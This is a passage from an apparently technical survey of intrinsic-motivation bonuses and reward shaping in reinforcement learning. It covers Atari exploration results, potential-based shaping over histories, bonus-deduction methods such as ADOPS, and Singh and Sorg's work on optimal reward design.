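The error is small for images like those the second network has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones, so it works much like a count. Because the target is a fixed function of the image the agent already has, a coin that shows one of two images is no longer a problem. The network can learn the output for each image even though it cannot learn which image comes next. A television with an endless supply of new images could still hold the agent's attention for a long time.

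The method scored an average of 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for an average human player and about 3,700 for the best earlier pseudo-count method. It needed 1.97 billion frames of play, or just over a year at normal speed. The same learner scored 2,497 without the bonus, whereas earlier standard agents had often scored close to zero, so part of the progress on this game came from the learner and the amount of training.

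Taïga and colleagues examined this possibility in *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2020). Earlier papers had combined their bonuses with different learners, so nobody could tell whether the bonus or the learner had produced the gains. Taïga and colleagues used the same learner, an improved deep Q-network called Rainbow, with each of the main bonuses, including pseudo-counts, the curiosity module and random network distillation. They compared the bonuses with ε-greedy exploration on the whole Atari set.

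The bonuses raised scores on Montezuma's Revenge, but gave no meaningful gain over ε-greedy on the other games with sparse rewards. On the easier games, the methods that did best on Montezuma's Revenge often did worse than ε-greedy. Neither tuning the bonuses on the easier games nor training on the hard ones for a billion frames instead of 200 million changed this. For years, researchers had measured progress largely by scores on Montezuma's Revenge, which turned out to be unusually favourable to bonuses.

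Novelty rewards had some use elsewhere. Agent57, a 2020 system from DeepMind, was the first to beat a standard human score on all 57 games in a common Atari benchmark. It combined random network distillation with a bonus for images new to the current attempt, and it learned how much weight to give curiosity in each game. That fits the finding of Taïga and colleagues, since a fixed bonus that helps in one game can hurt performance in another.

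### Curiosity in training language models

By 2026, intrinsic motivation had become one of several ways to get a learner to explore. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* treats it as one of twelve families of methods that change the reward or other guidance during training. Much of the new work applies intrinsic motivation to language models that learn to reason, which usually earn a reward only for the final answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists novelty and curiosity bonuses alongside methods such as tree search, which branches at key points in the reasoning, and curricula of gradually harder problems.

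A bonus is most useful here when every response fails. GRPO compares the responses to a question, so the model learns nothing if they are all wrong or all correct. *ExTra* (2026) aims to learn from both cases. It measures novelty without extra training, using the distance between sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. One wrong response can then score higher than another because it is more novel.

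Visit counts don't help in this setting because a model rarely writes the same long response twice, so researchers have had to find substitutes. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) describes CDE, a 2025 method that combines two of them. One is perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned lower probabilities to the words it wrote. It is 2 if each word had a probability of 0.5, and 10 if each had a probability of 0.1. The other is the disagreement among several critics, each of which estimates how well the response will do.

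Perplexity and disagreement among critics react differently to noise. Perplexity measures surprise, so a random string of words scores very high, and a model rewarded for perplexity alone could learn to write nonsense. Disagreement is closer to information gain. If a type of response succeeds half the time by chance, critics trained on enough data should all estimate 0.5, and the bonus disappears even though the outcome remains uncertain. Disagreement is still only a proxy, since critics can all agree on a wrong estimate.

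*SuS* (2026) measures surprise in the model's strategy rather than in single states. It combines a surprise reward, which alone might make exploration erratic, with a reward that alone would encourage repetition, and learns how to weight the two. It reports better results than existing methods on mathematical reasoning. Given the Atari results, a claim like this needs an independent comparison that tests every bonus on a wide range of tasks, with the same learner and the same amount of training.

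*Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* applies curiosity to an agent that operates phone apps. When the agent is uncertain in an app it has not seen before, it looks up outside information and writes a short guide to the app for later use. It earns no reward for being uncertain, so it has no incentive to stay that way, which avoids the noisy TV problem.

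## Keeping intrinsic rewards from replacing the task

A designer who adds a curiosity bonus to a task usually wants it to lead the agent to the task reward and then stop affecting its behaviour. Potential-based shaping makes this possible for rewards such as closeness to a goal, but Ng and colleagues' 1999 theorem does not cover curiosity.

### Rewards that depend on the past

The theorem applies to an added reward F(s, a, s') that is a fixed function of one transition. A count bonus of β/√n gives β for the first visit to a room and β/10 for the hundredth, even if the agent enters from the same state with the same action both times, so it is not a fixed function of the transition. Prediction-error rewards have the same problem, because the network making the predictions keeps learning from everything the agent sees. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues note in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For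 Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) that almost none of the intrinsic rewards in the literature can be written as a function of a single transition.

### Scaling, fading and separate policies

The simplest precaution is to multiply the bonus by a small weight and lower the weight until the agent stops neglecting the task. The designer has to notice the neglect first, and the safe weight depends on details of the task. For the agent that could watch coin flips forever, the safe weight was 0.04 with γ = 0.99 and 0.004 with γ = 0.999. A smaller bonus is also less useful for exploring. A 2022 method called EIPO adjusts the weight automatically, but it needs extra networks and has no proof that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

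Another option is to fade the bonus to zero during training, as policy invariant explicit shaping does with advice. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tried this on Montezuma's Revenge with random network distillation as the bonus, lowering its weight from 1 to 0 over the first half of training. The agent did well at first, but its scores fell rapidly as the weight approached zero and never recovered. Fading works only if the agent can manage without the bonus by the time it is gone, which was not the case in this game.

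A designer can also train separate policies for exploring and for the task. The exploring policy is trained on the bonus. The task policy learns from the same experience but uses only the task reward, so the bonus cannot change its objective. Q-learning allows this because its update uses the estimated value of the best next action, whichever action the exploring policy takes.

The bonus still determines what data the task learner receives. If the explorer spends 99 steps out of 100 in front of a random screen, only one step in 100 provides data about anything else. The task policy may also prefer states that the explorer rarely visits, where the task learner's estimates are poor, and the errors may not show until the task policy is used to choose actions. Many curiosity agents keep separate value estimates for the two rewards, but if a single policy acts on the sum of the estimates, the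 bonus can still replace the task.

### Learning as a decision problem

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) handles the dependence on history by making the history part of the state. It uses a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which the agent does not know which environment it is in and starts with a prior probability for each one it might face. Each state is a pair ⟨s, h⟩, where s is the environment's current state and h is the record of every state, action and reward so far. The agent uses h to update the probabilities.

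A policy for this larger problem specifies what to do after every possible history, so it is a complete learning algorithm. Q-learning is one example, since the history determines the values in its table. The return includes everything the agent earns while it is still learning. The best algorithm for a given prior, called Bayes-optimal, therefore explores only when the expected gain in later reward exceeds the expected reward lost by exploring. In this model, a count bonus is again a function of the state, because h contains the earlier visits.

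Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where each meal is worth 21. It can crawl to a nearby bush, which reduces its reward by 5. A meal at the bush has a 10% chance of being worth 150, and otherwise the bush has no food. The caterpillar can find out only by trying to eat there.

With γ = 0.95, eating at the weed forever is worth 21/0.05 = 420. If the caterpillar tries the bush instead, it can stay if it finds food and go back if it does not, which is worth

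−5 + 0.95 × [0.1 × 150/0.05 + 0.9 × (−5 × 0.95 + 0.95² × 420)] ≈ 600

It should therefore try the bush. But many learning algorithms choose as if they would learn nothing more. Such an algorithm compares fixed plans, without accounting for the option to change plans after seeing the bush. Going to the bush and staying there whatever happens is worth only −5 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 150/0.05 = 280. Since this is less than 420, the algorithm never leaves the weed.

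### The value of information and of opportunity

Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a state ⟨s, h⟩ into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the position s would be worth to an optimal learner that had only its initial beliefs, h₀. The value of information is the difference that the history makes:

V∗(s, h) = V∗(s, h₀) + [V∗(s, h) − V∗(s, h₀)]

The value of opportunity at the weed is 600. If the caterpillar has found the bush empty and returned to the weed, its state is worth 420, so the value of its information is −180. If it had found food at the bush and then returned to the weed, its state would be worth −5 + 0.95 × 3,000 = 2,845, and its information 2,245. By this definition, bad news has a negative value even though it helps the caterpillar choose well. The average of the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.1 × 2,245 − 0.9 × 180 = 62.5, which is the caterpillar's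 expected gain from learning for free what is in the bush.

An added reward can make up for a learner's misjudgment of the value of opportunity or of information. A shaping reward for approaching a visible goal signals opportunity to a new learner, which does not yet know that states near the goal are worth more. Most curiosity rewards signal information. Some rewards signal both. In a mining game, for example, a bonus for chopping wood for the first time marks a new skill and a step towards making a pickaxe.

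This also gives a common explanation for the failures. An added reward misleads the agent when it is high where the value it is supposed to signal is low.

| Added reward | What it signals | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Points scored in a game | Good opportunities | Games that are not won on points |
| Prediction error | Useful information | Random events, which teach nothing |
| Novelty | Useful information | An endless supply of new but useless images |
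| Information gain | Useful information | Facts that have no bearing on the task |
| Penalty for surprise | Poor opportunities | Places that are unpredictable but safe |

For example, a penalty for surprise could keep a driverless taxi away from erratic drivers before it has had an accident. But if the penalty also covered changing advertisements, the taxi would take needless detours around Times Square. The same reward can help in one set of environments and harm in another. A designer can rarely calculate the two values, because that requires a prior and a plan for every possible history. In practice, the framework is more useful for diagnosing a bad bonus than for finding the right one.

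### Potentials over histories

Once the history is part of the state, the potential can depend on it too:

F = γΦ(hₜ₊₁) − Φ(hₜ)

The potential function Φ stays fixed while the history it takes as input grows. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes such potentials from those whose formula changes during training.

For example, Φ(h) can be the number of distinct states the agent has visited. With γ = 0.99, an agent that has visited 50 states gets 0.99 × 51 − 50 = 0.49 for entering a new one and 0.99 × 50 − 50 = −0.50 for entering a familiar one. After 200 states, a new one gives −1.01 and a familiar one −2.00. The reward for novelty eventually becomes negative, but entering a new state always gives 0.99 more than entering a familiar one.

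Lidayan and colleagues prove two results about these potentials, the first of which concerns learning algorithms. Over the agent's whole life, the added rewards telescope to −Φ(h₀), which is the same for every algorithm, so adding them does not change which algorithm is best. For any added reward that does not have this form, they construct a case where the best algorithm does change.

This result is useful for meta-learning, in which an outer learner searches for a good learning algorithm. It does not show that a given algorithm, such as Q-learning with a count potential, will end up with the best policy for the task. An ordinary learner chooses a policy for one episode at a time, and over an episode of N steps the added rewards leave

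γᴺΦ(hₜ₊ₙ) − Φ(hₜ)

where hₜ₊ₙ here stands for the history at the end of the episode. The first term depends on what the agent does. With the count potential, γ = 0.99 and episodes of 50 steps, each new state adds about 0.61 to the return of the episode, so a policy that looks for new states can beat the best policy for the task.

The second result covers ordinary learning if Φ is bounded and never decreases, because such a potential must eventually almost stop rising. For any margin ε, there is a point in training after which any policy the learner reaches that maximises the total reward is within ε of optimal for the task. The count potential qualifies if the number of states is finite, because it stops rising once the agent has seen them all. The result does not limit how long training must run before the guarantee applies.

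The proof also assumes that all episodes have the same length. Suppose the agent has seen all 50 states of a small world, so it receives a reward of −0.50 at every step. Over 50 steps the discounted total is about −19.8, but if the agent can end the episode after 10 steps, the total is only −4.8, so it gains 15 by stopping early. To prevent this, the program has to add the rewards for the missing steps when an episode ends early.

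### Slot machines and Mountain Car

Lidayan and colleagues tested the first result on a meta-learning problem with two slot-machine arms. One arm paid out with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1, in random order, and the inner learner had ten pulls. Without shaping, the outer learner began with algorithms that switched arms too often and improved on them gradually. Shaping helped it find the optimal strategy sooner, using a potential equal to the number of times the inner learner had pulled the first arm to pay out.

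When they used the same number directly as a reward, the outer learner settled on an algorithm that stayed with the first winning arm too long. Without discounting, an agent that wins on its first pull and never switches collects 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 in added reward, while the task reward cannot exceed 10. The agent therefore stays even when the poor arm won first.

They tested the second result on Mountain Car, using the car's distance from the bottom of the valley, on either side, in three ways with ten runs each. As a direct reward, the distance led the car to avoid the goal and keep collecting reward. As an ordinary potential, it preserved the optimal policy but did not speed up learning, possibly because the car lost reward each time it rolled back. The third version used a potential based on the greatest distance the car had reached so far in training, smoothed over time. This potential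 never falls when the car rolls back, and the car learned to reach the goal sooner.

The bandit and Mountain Car potentials drew on knowledge of the task. Lidayan and colleagues also converted a more general curiosity reward, prediction error, which does not meet the conditions because it can rise and fall. They replaced it with two potentials, the error of a fixed model on the current state and the best accuracy so far of a learned model on a fixed set of transitions. They tested the conversion in a row of eight states with a random "TV" near one end and a reward at the other. An agent with the original bonus learned to watch the TV if the bonus was large enough, while an agent with the converted bonus found the reward faster than one with no bonus. But Lidayan and colleagues had chosen a fixed model whose errors were largest in the half of the row that contained the reward, so this is weak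 evidence that the conversion works when nobody knows where the reward is.

### Taking the bonus back

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues used a different method for tasks that end. The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when the program deducts them all:

−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + Fₙ₋₂/γ)

Here Fₙ₋₂ is the bonus on the second-to-last step. Dividing by powers of γ makes up for the discounting of the final step. With γ = 0.9 and bonuses of 1 on the first three steps of a four-step episode, the discounted bonuses total 2.71. The deduction is 3.72, which also comes to 2.71 after discounting.

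At any point in the episode, the remaining deduction for past bonuses is fixed, and any new bonus will cancel out. The agent's next action therefore cannot change the net total of its bonuses, as long as no bonus depends on the agent's later actions. Forbes and colleagues exclude empowerment because of this condition, although empowerment as originally defined depends on which actions are available from a state, not on which ones the agent later takes.

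They deliberately put the deduction at the end, where the agent takes longest to learn about it, so that the bonuses can guide its exploration until it does. As a side effect, the agent may learn to associate the last states of an episode with a large penalty, even if they are close to the goal. A normalised version therefore first subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that the deduction averages zero.

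They tested both versions in a small grid world where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The bonus was α divided by the number of times the agent had visited the state in the current episode. The table shows how many million training steps the agent took before it reliably reached the goal, with the average length of its later episodes in brackets.

| Setting | Normalised deduction | Plain deduction | Bonus kept | No bonus |
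|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | 1.67 (36.4) | 2.29 (37.1) | 1.46 (37.3) | 2.95 (35.9) |
| α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | 1.67 (51.8) | Never | 2.88 (60.5) | Never |
| α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 | 1.26 (51.2) | Never | 6.07 (62.0) | Never |

The normalised deduction helped most with the largest bonus, which changed the optimal policy most often. With the smallest bonus, the agent learned faster when it kept the bonus. Forbes and colleagues suggest the agent may have discovered the deduction before it solved the task, and so ignored the bonus too early.

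The deduction grows too large in long episodes. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step could lead to a deduction of about 600 in the grid world, where episodes lasted at most 640 steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, where an episode can last 4,500 steps, the deduction could exceed 10¹⁹. When Forbes and colleagues tried the method on this game in 2025, the agent almost immediately settled on standing still and never scored.

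*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), a follow-up by the same group, had proposed deducting each bonus after a set delay instead of at the end. It proved that every valid scheme of this kind is equivalent to a potential-based reward. With a delay of one step, which worked best on Montezuma's Revenge, each reward is Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁/γ, the same form as the look-back advice of Wiewiora and his co-authors. This avoids the enormous deductions, but the agent loses each bonus one step after receiving it, and it scored significantly worse than an agent that kept the bonus.

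### Correcting only the harmful bonuses

Forbes and colleagues therefore stopped requiring the bonuses to cancel. Their 2025 method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), changes a bonus only if it would reverse the task's verdict on an action. It uses separate estimates of the value of a state for the task and for the bonus. Suppose these are 5 and 2, for a total of 7. The method treats three possible actions as follows:

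- An action worth 4 for the task and 2.5 in bonuses has a total of 6.5. It is worse than average for the task and still looks worse than average, so its bonus stays the same.
- An action worth 4 for the task and 4 in bonuses has a total of 8. The method lowers its bonus until the total is just below 7.
- An action worth 6 for the task and 0.5 in bonuses has a total of 6.5. The method raises its bonus until the total is 7.

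The agent can therefore keep earning more in bonuses for some actions than for others. The method also works for tasks that never end and for bonuses that depend on later actions. The proof assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that the learner will not settle on a policy if changing one action in one state would be clearly better.

Early in a sparse-reward task, the estimates are far from accurate. Before the first task reward, they should be about the same for every action, so small errors determine which actions count as worse than average. The method then removes the advantage of any novel action in that group. This may explain why the best version, ADOPES, phases the corrections in gradually over training.

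On Montezuma's Revenge, all three versions of ADOPS scored significantly higher than fading the bonus or deducting it after a delay. Each ADOPS version and the fading bonus had 20 runs, while each version of the delayed deduction had ten. The versions that deducted the bonus at the end of the episode never scored, but each had only one run. ADOPES was the only ADOPS version that was significantly better than keeping the bonus unchanged (p = 0.038). This is modest evidence, since it comes from the best of three versions on a single game that is known to favour exploration bonuses.

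### What a cancelling bonus gives up

A bonus that cancels out can help only while the agent's estimates are wrong. An agent that could plan perfectly would act the same with or without the bonus, because it makes no difference to the agent's total reward. Cancelling can also remove useful guidance. Adding a copy of the task reward does no harm, but the deduction schemes would still turn that copy into a reward whose total the agent's next action cannot affect.

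Lidayan and colleagues argue that a bonus meant to measure information should not be deducted at the end of each episode, because what the agent has learned is still useful in the next one. They define potentials over histories, which carry the bonus into later episodes and cancel it only over the agent's whole life.

But a designer may not want to preserve the best learning algorithm. With γ = 0.8 instead of 0.95, the caterpillar can expect 105 from staying at the weed and only about 100 from trying the bush. An optimal learner therefore stays at the weed, even if the bush is full of food. A designer who trains an agent in simulation and cares only about the final policy would want it to try the bush. No potential over histories can change the optimal learner's decision, because it adds the same total to every algorithm's return, but a one-off bonus of 5 for visiting a new place would be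 enough.

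## Searching for the best reward for a given learner

A bonus that sends the caterpillar to the bush is useful because of what the caterpillar then does, even though the bonus changes which learning algorithm is best. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) proposed judging the entire reward function by its effects in this way, including the part that normally defines the task. The measure is how well a particular agent does over its lifetime when it learns from that reward.

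### One function for the agent, another for the designer

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns from the task reward, and the designer adds up the same reward to judge the agent. Singh and colleagues use a separate function for each purpose. The agent learns from a reward r, while the designer's objective J scores the agent's whole history h. They call this score fitness because they had evolution in mind, where it might be the number of an animal's offspring.

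The optimal reward for an agent A is then

r∗ = argmax E[J(h)]

The maximum is over all the reward functions that A can use. Each history comes from letting A learn with reward r for its whole life in an environment drawn at random from those the agent might face. The expectation averages over the choice of environment and the chance events during the agent's life.

If the candidates include the designer's objective written as a reward, the optimal reward can never do worse than that objective. The definition doesn't settle whether another reward does better. The optimal reward also depends on the agent, so a reward that is optimal for one learner may be a poor choice for another. Policy invariance, by contrast, depends only on the rewards and the environment.

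In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman combined evolution with learning in a simulated world. Its creatures inherited a way of evaluating their situation and learned from those evaluations. Singh and colleagues cite this work as a forerunner but note that it evolved secondary rewards (in effect, value estimates) and had no theoretical framework.

### The hungry-thirsty world

Singh and colleagues tested the definition in a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Food is in one corner and water in another, and their locations stay fixed for an agent's whole life but vary between agents. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step, but the agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. Drinking stops its thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 on each step.

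The designer's objective is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, and thirst does not count. The agent used ε-greedy Q-learning for 75,000 steps, and its state consisted of its position, its hunger and its thirst. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gives a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and thirst. They gave every candidate its best step size and exploration rate from a coarse grid of settings. The best reward was:

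| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Many reward functions outperformed every function based on hunger alone, and all of the better ones penalised thirst. Singh and colleagues measured this penalty when the agent was hungry, as it nearly always was. Under the best reward function, a hungry agent received −0.01 when it was not thirsty and −0.05 when it was, a penalty of 0.04. Performance peaked sharply around that value.

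The penalty helps because drinking is useful only for letting the agent eat later. Food and water are at least five moves apart, so an agent that has just drunk has at most a 0.9⁵ = 59% chance of reaching the food while it can still eat. If food and water are in diagonally opposite corners, the chance is at most 35%. An agent rewarded only for eating has to learn the connection between drinking and eating despite a long delay and many failed trips, whereas with the penalty, its reward improves as soon as it drinks.

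A larger penalty does harm because the agent can avoid thirst by staying at the water and drinking. Some rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time than the best one did, but the agent then ate too rarely. The soccer robot that kept touching the ball had the same problem.

Some of the rewards in the search also helped the agent explore. The simplest hunger-based rewards, which were positive after eating and zero otherwise, did very badly. Singh and colleagues suggest that this was because these rewards could not be negative for ordinary steps. A negative reward for each step makes untried actions look better, as in Koenig and Simmons's experiments. But the best hunger-based reward could be negative for ordinary steps and still did worse than the best reward with a thirst penalty, so the thirst penalty had a benefit beyond encouraging exploration.

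With unlimited time, Q-learning would have learned to drink even if only eating were rewarded. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty speeds up learning within a fixed lifetime. It didn't test whether a direct penalty is better than a good potential, because every candidate reward depended on a single state, and potential-based rewards depend on two successive states.

### Playing with boxes before there is food

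In another experiment, Singh and colleagues replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the food escapes unless the agent eats it on that step. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. The objective is the number of meals, and the search covered 54,000 rewards based on hunger and the state of the boxes.

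In one version, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. An agent rewarded only for eating learns nothing about the boxes during this time, because every step earns the same reward. The best reward gave 0.5 after a meal if both boxes were open and 0.3 if only one was. When the agent was hungry, it gave −0.01 if one box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise. An agent with this reward learned to open boxes while they were still empty, and ate at a nearly constant rate from the moment food appeared. An agent with the best hunger-based reward started learning about the boxes only then.

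The best reward also changed the behavior the agent settled on. Singh, Lewis and colleagues report in their more detailed 2010 paper that an agent with the hunger-based reward mostly waited beside one box for it to close, while an agent with the best reward ran back and forth between the two boxes. Moving between them gave more food in most environments, because a box takes ten steps to close on average and the trip is usually shorter.

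Singh and colleagues call the reward for water extrinsic and the reward for opening boxes intrinsic, but they conclude that the two kinds differ only in degree. Their results support this, because the same kind of search found both rewards, and each is given for a step towards food that does not itself count as success. Even a reward for eating is indirect if success is measured by number of offspring.

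The search was limited to rewards the researchers had defined, which depended on hunger and on whether the boxes were open. It could therefore find that opening boxes was worth rewarding, but it could not have found a reward for curiosity about prediction errors. It compared rewards only by the designer's objective, using none of the four criteria for an intrinsic reward discussed earlier.

### Why an unlimited agent needs only the designer's objective

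Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, asked when a reward other than the designer's objective can help. Suppose an agent has unlimited computing power and memory, so it can follow any rule for turning its history into actions. If its reward is the designer's objective, it will follow the rule with the highest expected score, and no other reward can lead it to a better one. A different reward can therefore help only a limited agent, such as one that plans only a few steps ahead, has a poor model of the world, or learns too slowly for the length of its life.

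A different reward may not help a limited agent. Sorg (2011) points out in *The Optimal Reward Problem* that an agent that is bad at maximising one reward will generally be bad at maximising others too. Sorg and colleagues still conjectured that some other reward helps in many environments, and they tested this by giving agents specific limits.

In their first test, a bird lives in a 3 × 3 grid of three corridors joined at one end. A worm sits at the closed end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the closed end of one of the other two. The bird can see the worm and learns a model of the world, but plans only d steps ahead. The objective is the average number of worms eaten per step. From some positions, the bird has to look eight steps ahead to find a plan that reaches the worm. If d is less than eight, all its plans from those positions look equally good, so it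 moves at random.

Sorg and colleagues added a reward of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that state. The reward is 0 if the bird repeats the action at once, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. For each planning depth, they searched for the best weights on this reward and the reward for eating. The added reward made no difference at a depth of 0, where the bird doesn't plan, or at depths of 8 and 9, where it already behaved optimally. It helped greatly at depths of 1 to 7. In some cases, a bird with the best reward did at least as well as one that looked two steps further ahead with the objective as its reward.

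The next test put no limit on how far ahead the bird could plan, but the bird could see the worm only when both were in the same square. Its model treated what it saw as the full state of the world. The table converts average scores into worms eaten over 200,000 steps.

| Agent | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 1,200 |
| Reward for eating only | 2 |
| Best combination of rewards | 14,900 |
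| Agent that keeps track of where the worm could be | 23,060 |

The bird rewarded with the designer's own objective did hundreds of times worse than chance. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, who used the same world, explain that the bird gets stuck because its model "hallucinates" food in places where it has eaten before. The best reward put nearly seven times as much weight on neglected actions as on eating, which kept the bird searching even though its model was just as wrong.

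Potential-based shaping could not have helped this bird. The bird computes the best plan in its model at every step, and the policy invariance theorem holds for any transition probabilities, including wrong ones, so shaping would have left that plan unchanged. The bonus also must not fade, because the worm keeps moving. Most methods for keeping intrinsic rewards from replacing the task would have removed what made this bonus work.

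Potentials can help a planner that stops after d steps. The shaping rewards along its plan add up to γᵈΦ(s_d) − Φ(s₀), so it plans as if Φ were the value of the state where it stops. Sorg compared such potentials with more flexible rewards in the board game Othello, using a sampling-based planner. The flexible rewards did better when the planner looked 16 moves ahead. At 32 moves, the best rewards of the two kinds were statistically indistinguishable.

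### Rewarding an agent for avoiding what it cannot model

Sorg and colleagues also built a world with a dark room, where the bird's location sensor cannot distinguish two neighbouring squares. A bird rewarded only for eating kept entering the room and coming out on the same side, expecting to sometimes emerge on the other. The best reward included a large penalty for places where the bird's model was persistently wrong and a small bonus for actions it had rarely tried. With this reward, the bird took the long way round and scored 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 when it was rewarded only for eating.

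This penalty is the opposite of Schmidhuber's original curiosity reward. Seeking out prediction errors would not help this bird, because its model cannot represent where it is in the dark room. The penalty averages signed errors, which cancel out if the model has the right probabilities, so the bird does not avoid places that are merely random.

Sorg and colleagues then put the same bird in a world where a large fan blows it away from the worm. They tuned the weights again and also tested each world's reward in the other.

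| Reward | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Tuned for the dark room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Tuned for the fan | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Best route around the obstacle | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

The rewards carried over well because both worlds exposed the same weakness in the bird's model. But in each of these tests, Sorg and colleagues built the worlds themselves, studied the agent's limit first, and chose features that might offset it, so the search only had to find the weights. Their last test used a standard problem, Acrobot, in which an agent swings up a two-part pendulum. Adding a reward for the height of the tip helped a Q-learner at every resolution of its value estimates except the coarsest.

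### When the best reward reverses the designer's preferences

Sorg gives an example in which the best reward contradicts the objective. An agent in a 6 × 6 grid can eat worms in one corner, which are worth 0.04 each to the designer. It can also carry a worm to another corner and use it to catch a fish, which is worth 1. Eating worms is easy to learn, while learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps.

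For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly encouraged eating worms and punished eating fish, although the designer valued a fish 25 times as much. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, it rewarded eating fish and punished eating worms. An agent whose reward was the designer's objective, adjusted only by a constant to improve exploration, gained from fishing only when its lifetime was about 40,000 steps or longer.

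A rough calculation shows why the change comes where it does. A fishing trip takes at least 12 steps: five moves each way, one step to pick up the worm and one to eat the fish. Fishing is therefore worth at most 1/12, or about 0.083 per step, compared with 0.04 for eating worms. If the agent earns nothing while it learns to fish, a life of T steps is long enough when

0.083(T − 12,000) > 0.04T

which is true for T above about 23,000. Random actions and occasional mistakes push the real threshold somewhat higher.

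The threshold also depends on how the agent learns. When Sorg made the agent take more random actions, it was more likely to eat its bait on the way, and the lifetime had to be longer before the best reward favored fish. A reward tuned to one lifetime and exploration rate can therefore be badly wrong for another. For example, an agent given the best reward for a 20,000-step lifetime would keep avoiding fish even if it lived much longer.

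### Adjusting the reward while the agent learns

The early experiments tested each candidate reward in separate lifetimes. In the hungry-thirsty world, running one lifetime for each of the 3,240 rewards takes 243 million steps in total, not counting repeat runs to average out chance. Sorg describes a more efficient method called policy gradient for reward design (PGRD), which adjusts the reward during a single lifetime.

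This method works for an agent that plans with a model. The agent uses the reward function to plan its actions, so the weights in the reward also determine its policy, and the program can adjust them like any other policy parameters. The agent must choose with some randomness, taking each action with a probability proportional to e^(τQ), where Q is the action's planned value and τ sets how strongly the agent favours the best action.

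Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as eating and the time since an action was last tried. If a weight rises slightly, the planned value of an action rises in proportion to the discounted total of that feature along the best plan starting with that action. Write Z(a) for this total. After the agent takes action a, the program calculates

g = τ[Z(a) − average of Z over the actions, weighted by their probabilities]

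This measures how much a higher weight would have favoured the action the agent took. The program keeps a fading sum of recent values of g and, on each step, changes the weight by

step size × objective reward received × fading sum of g

Suppose the bird can go left or right with equal probability, and Z is 2 for left and 1 for right. With τ = 1, going left gives g = 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and going right gives −0.5. Finding a worm soon after going left raises the weight on neglected actions, while finding one soon after going right lowers it. Over many choices, the weight rises if neglected actions tend to lead to more worms.

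The extra computation grows only linearly with the number of weights. Sorg proved that under certain conditions the weights converge, typically to a local optimum, so a much better reward may still exist. He reports that the method produced better agents than the designer's own reward did in several environments. If the agent plans only one step ahead, the method reduces to an ordinary way of learning a policy directly.

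### Is the search worth the trouble?

Even a small search for a reward uses computing power that could have gone into the agent. For example, a bird that can look eight steps ahead needs no bonus, and a Q-learner with 243 million steps might not need a thirst penalty. Sorg acknowledges that his experiments ignored the resources needed to find the reward, and he calls for a comparison with other uses of them. Searching is most justified when many agents can share the result, as members of a species share what evolution finds. It is also well justified when more experience would not remove the agent's limitation, as in the dark room.

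A designer could also search for a good policy directly, instead of searching for a reward. Sorg replies that a search over rewards need not rule out any policy, because a reward of 0 for the action a policy recommends and −1 for every other action makes that policy optimal in any environment. But a reward can also let the agent work out the details. A penalty for places the bird models badly leads it around the dark room in one environment and around the fan in another, while a fixed route would work in only one of these environments.

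These results concern new environments, and the fishing example suggests that moving a reward to a new learner is harder. But *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng et al., 2020) reports small proof-of-concept experiments in which reward functions learned over many agent lifetimes also helped other kinds of learner.

The search also needs an objective that a program can calculate for every history. Sorg assumes that designers know what they want, and sets aside cases where they later discover an omission, such as a rule against a driverless car using the hard shoulder. A search that is good at finding rewards that score well on a faulty objective would make such an omission more harmful.

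### Learned rewards

Later researchers replaced the short list of weights with neural networks. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, credit Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) with a method that trains such a network by gradient, without an exhaustive search. At one level of training, the agent changes its policy to earn more of the learned reward. At the other, the program changes the learned reward so that the resulting policy also earns more of the task reward.

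Wang and colleagues simplify the second level. Their learned reward is a weighted sum of events that a designer has listed, such as eating and drinking. At intervals, the program calculates two directions in which it could adjust the policy: the direction z_ex that would raise the task reward fastest, and the direction z_in that would raise the learned reward fastest. It then changes the weights to increase

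z_ex · z_in − β‖z_in‖

The first term is large when the two directions agree. The second penalizes the length of z_in, with a weight β that the designer sets. They tested this on five tasks, including a 5 × 5 version of the hungry-thirsty world, and report faster learning and better results than the methods they compared it with.

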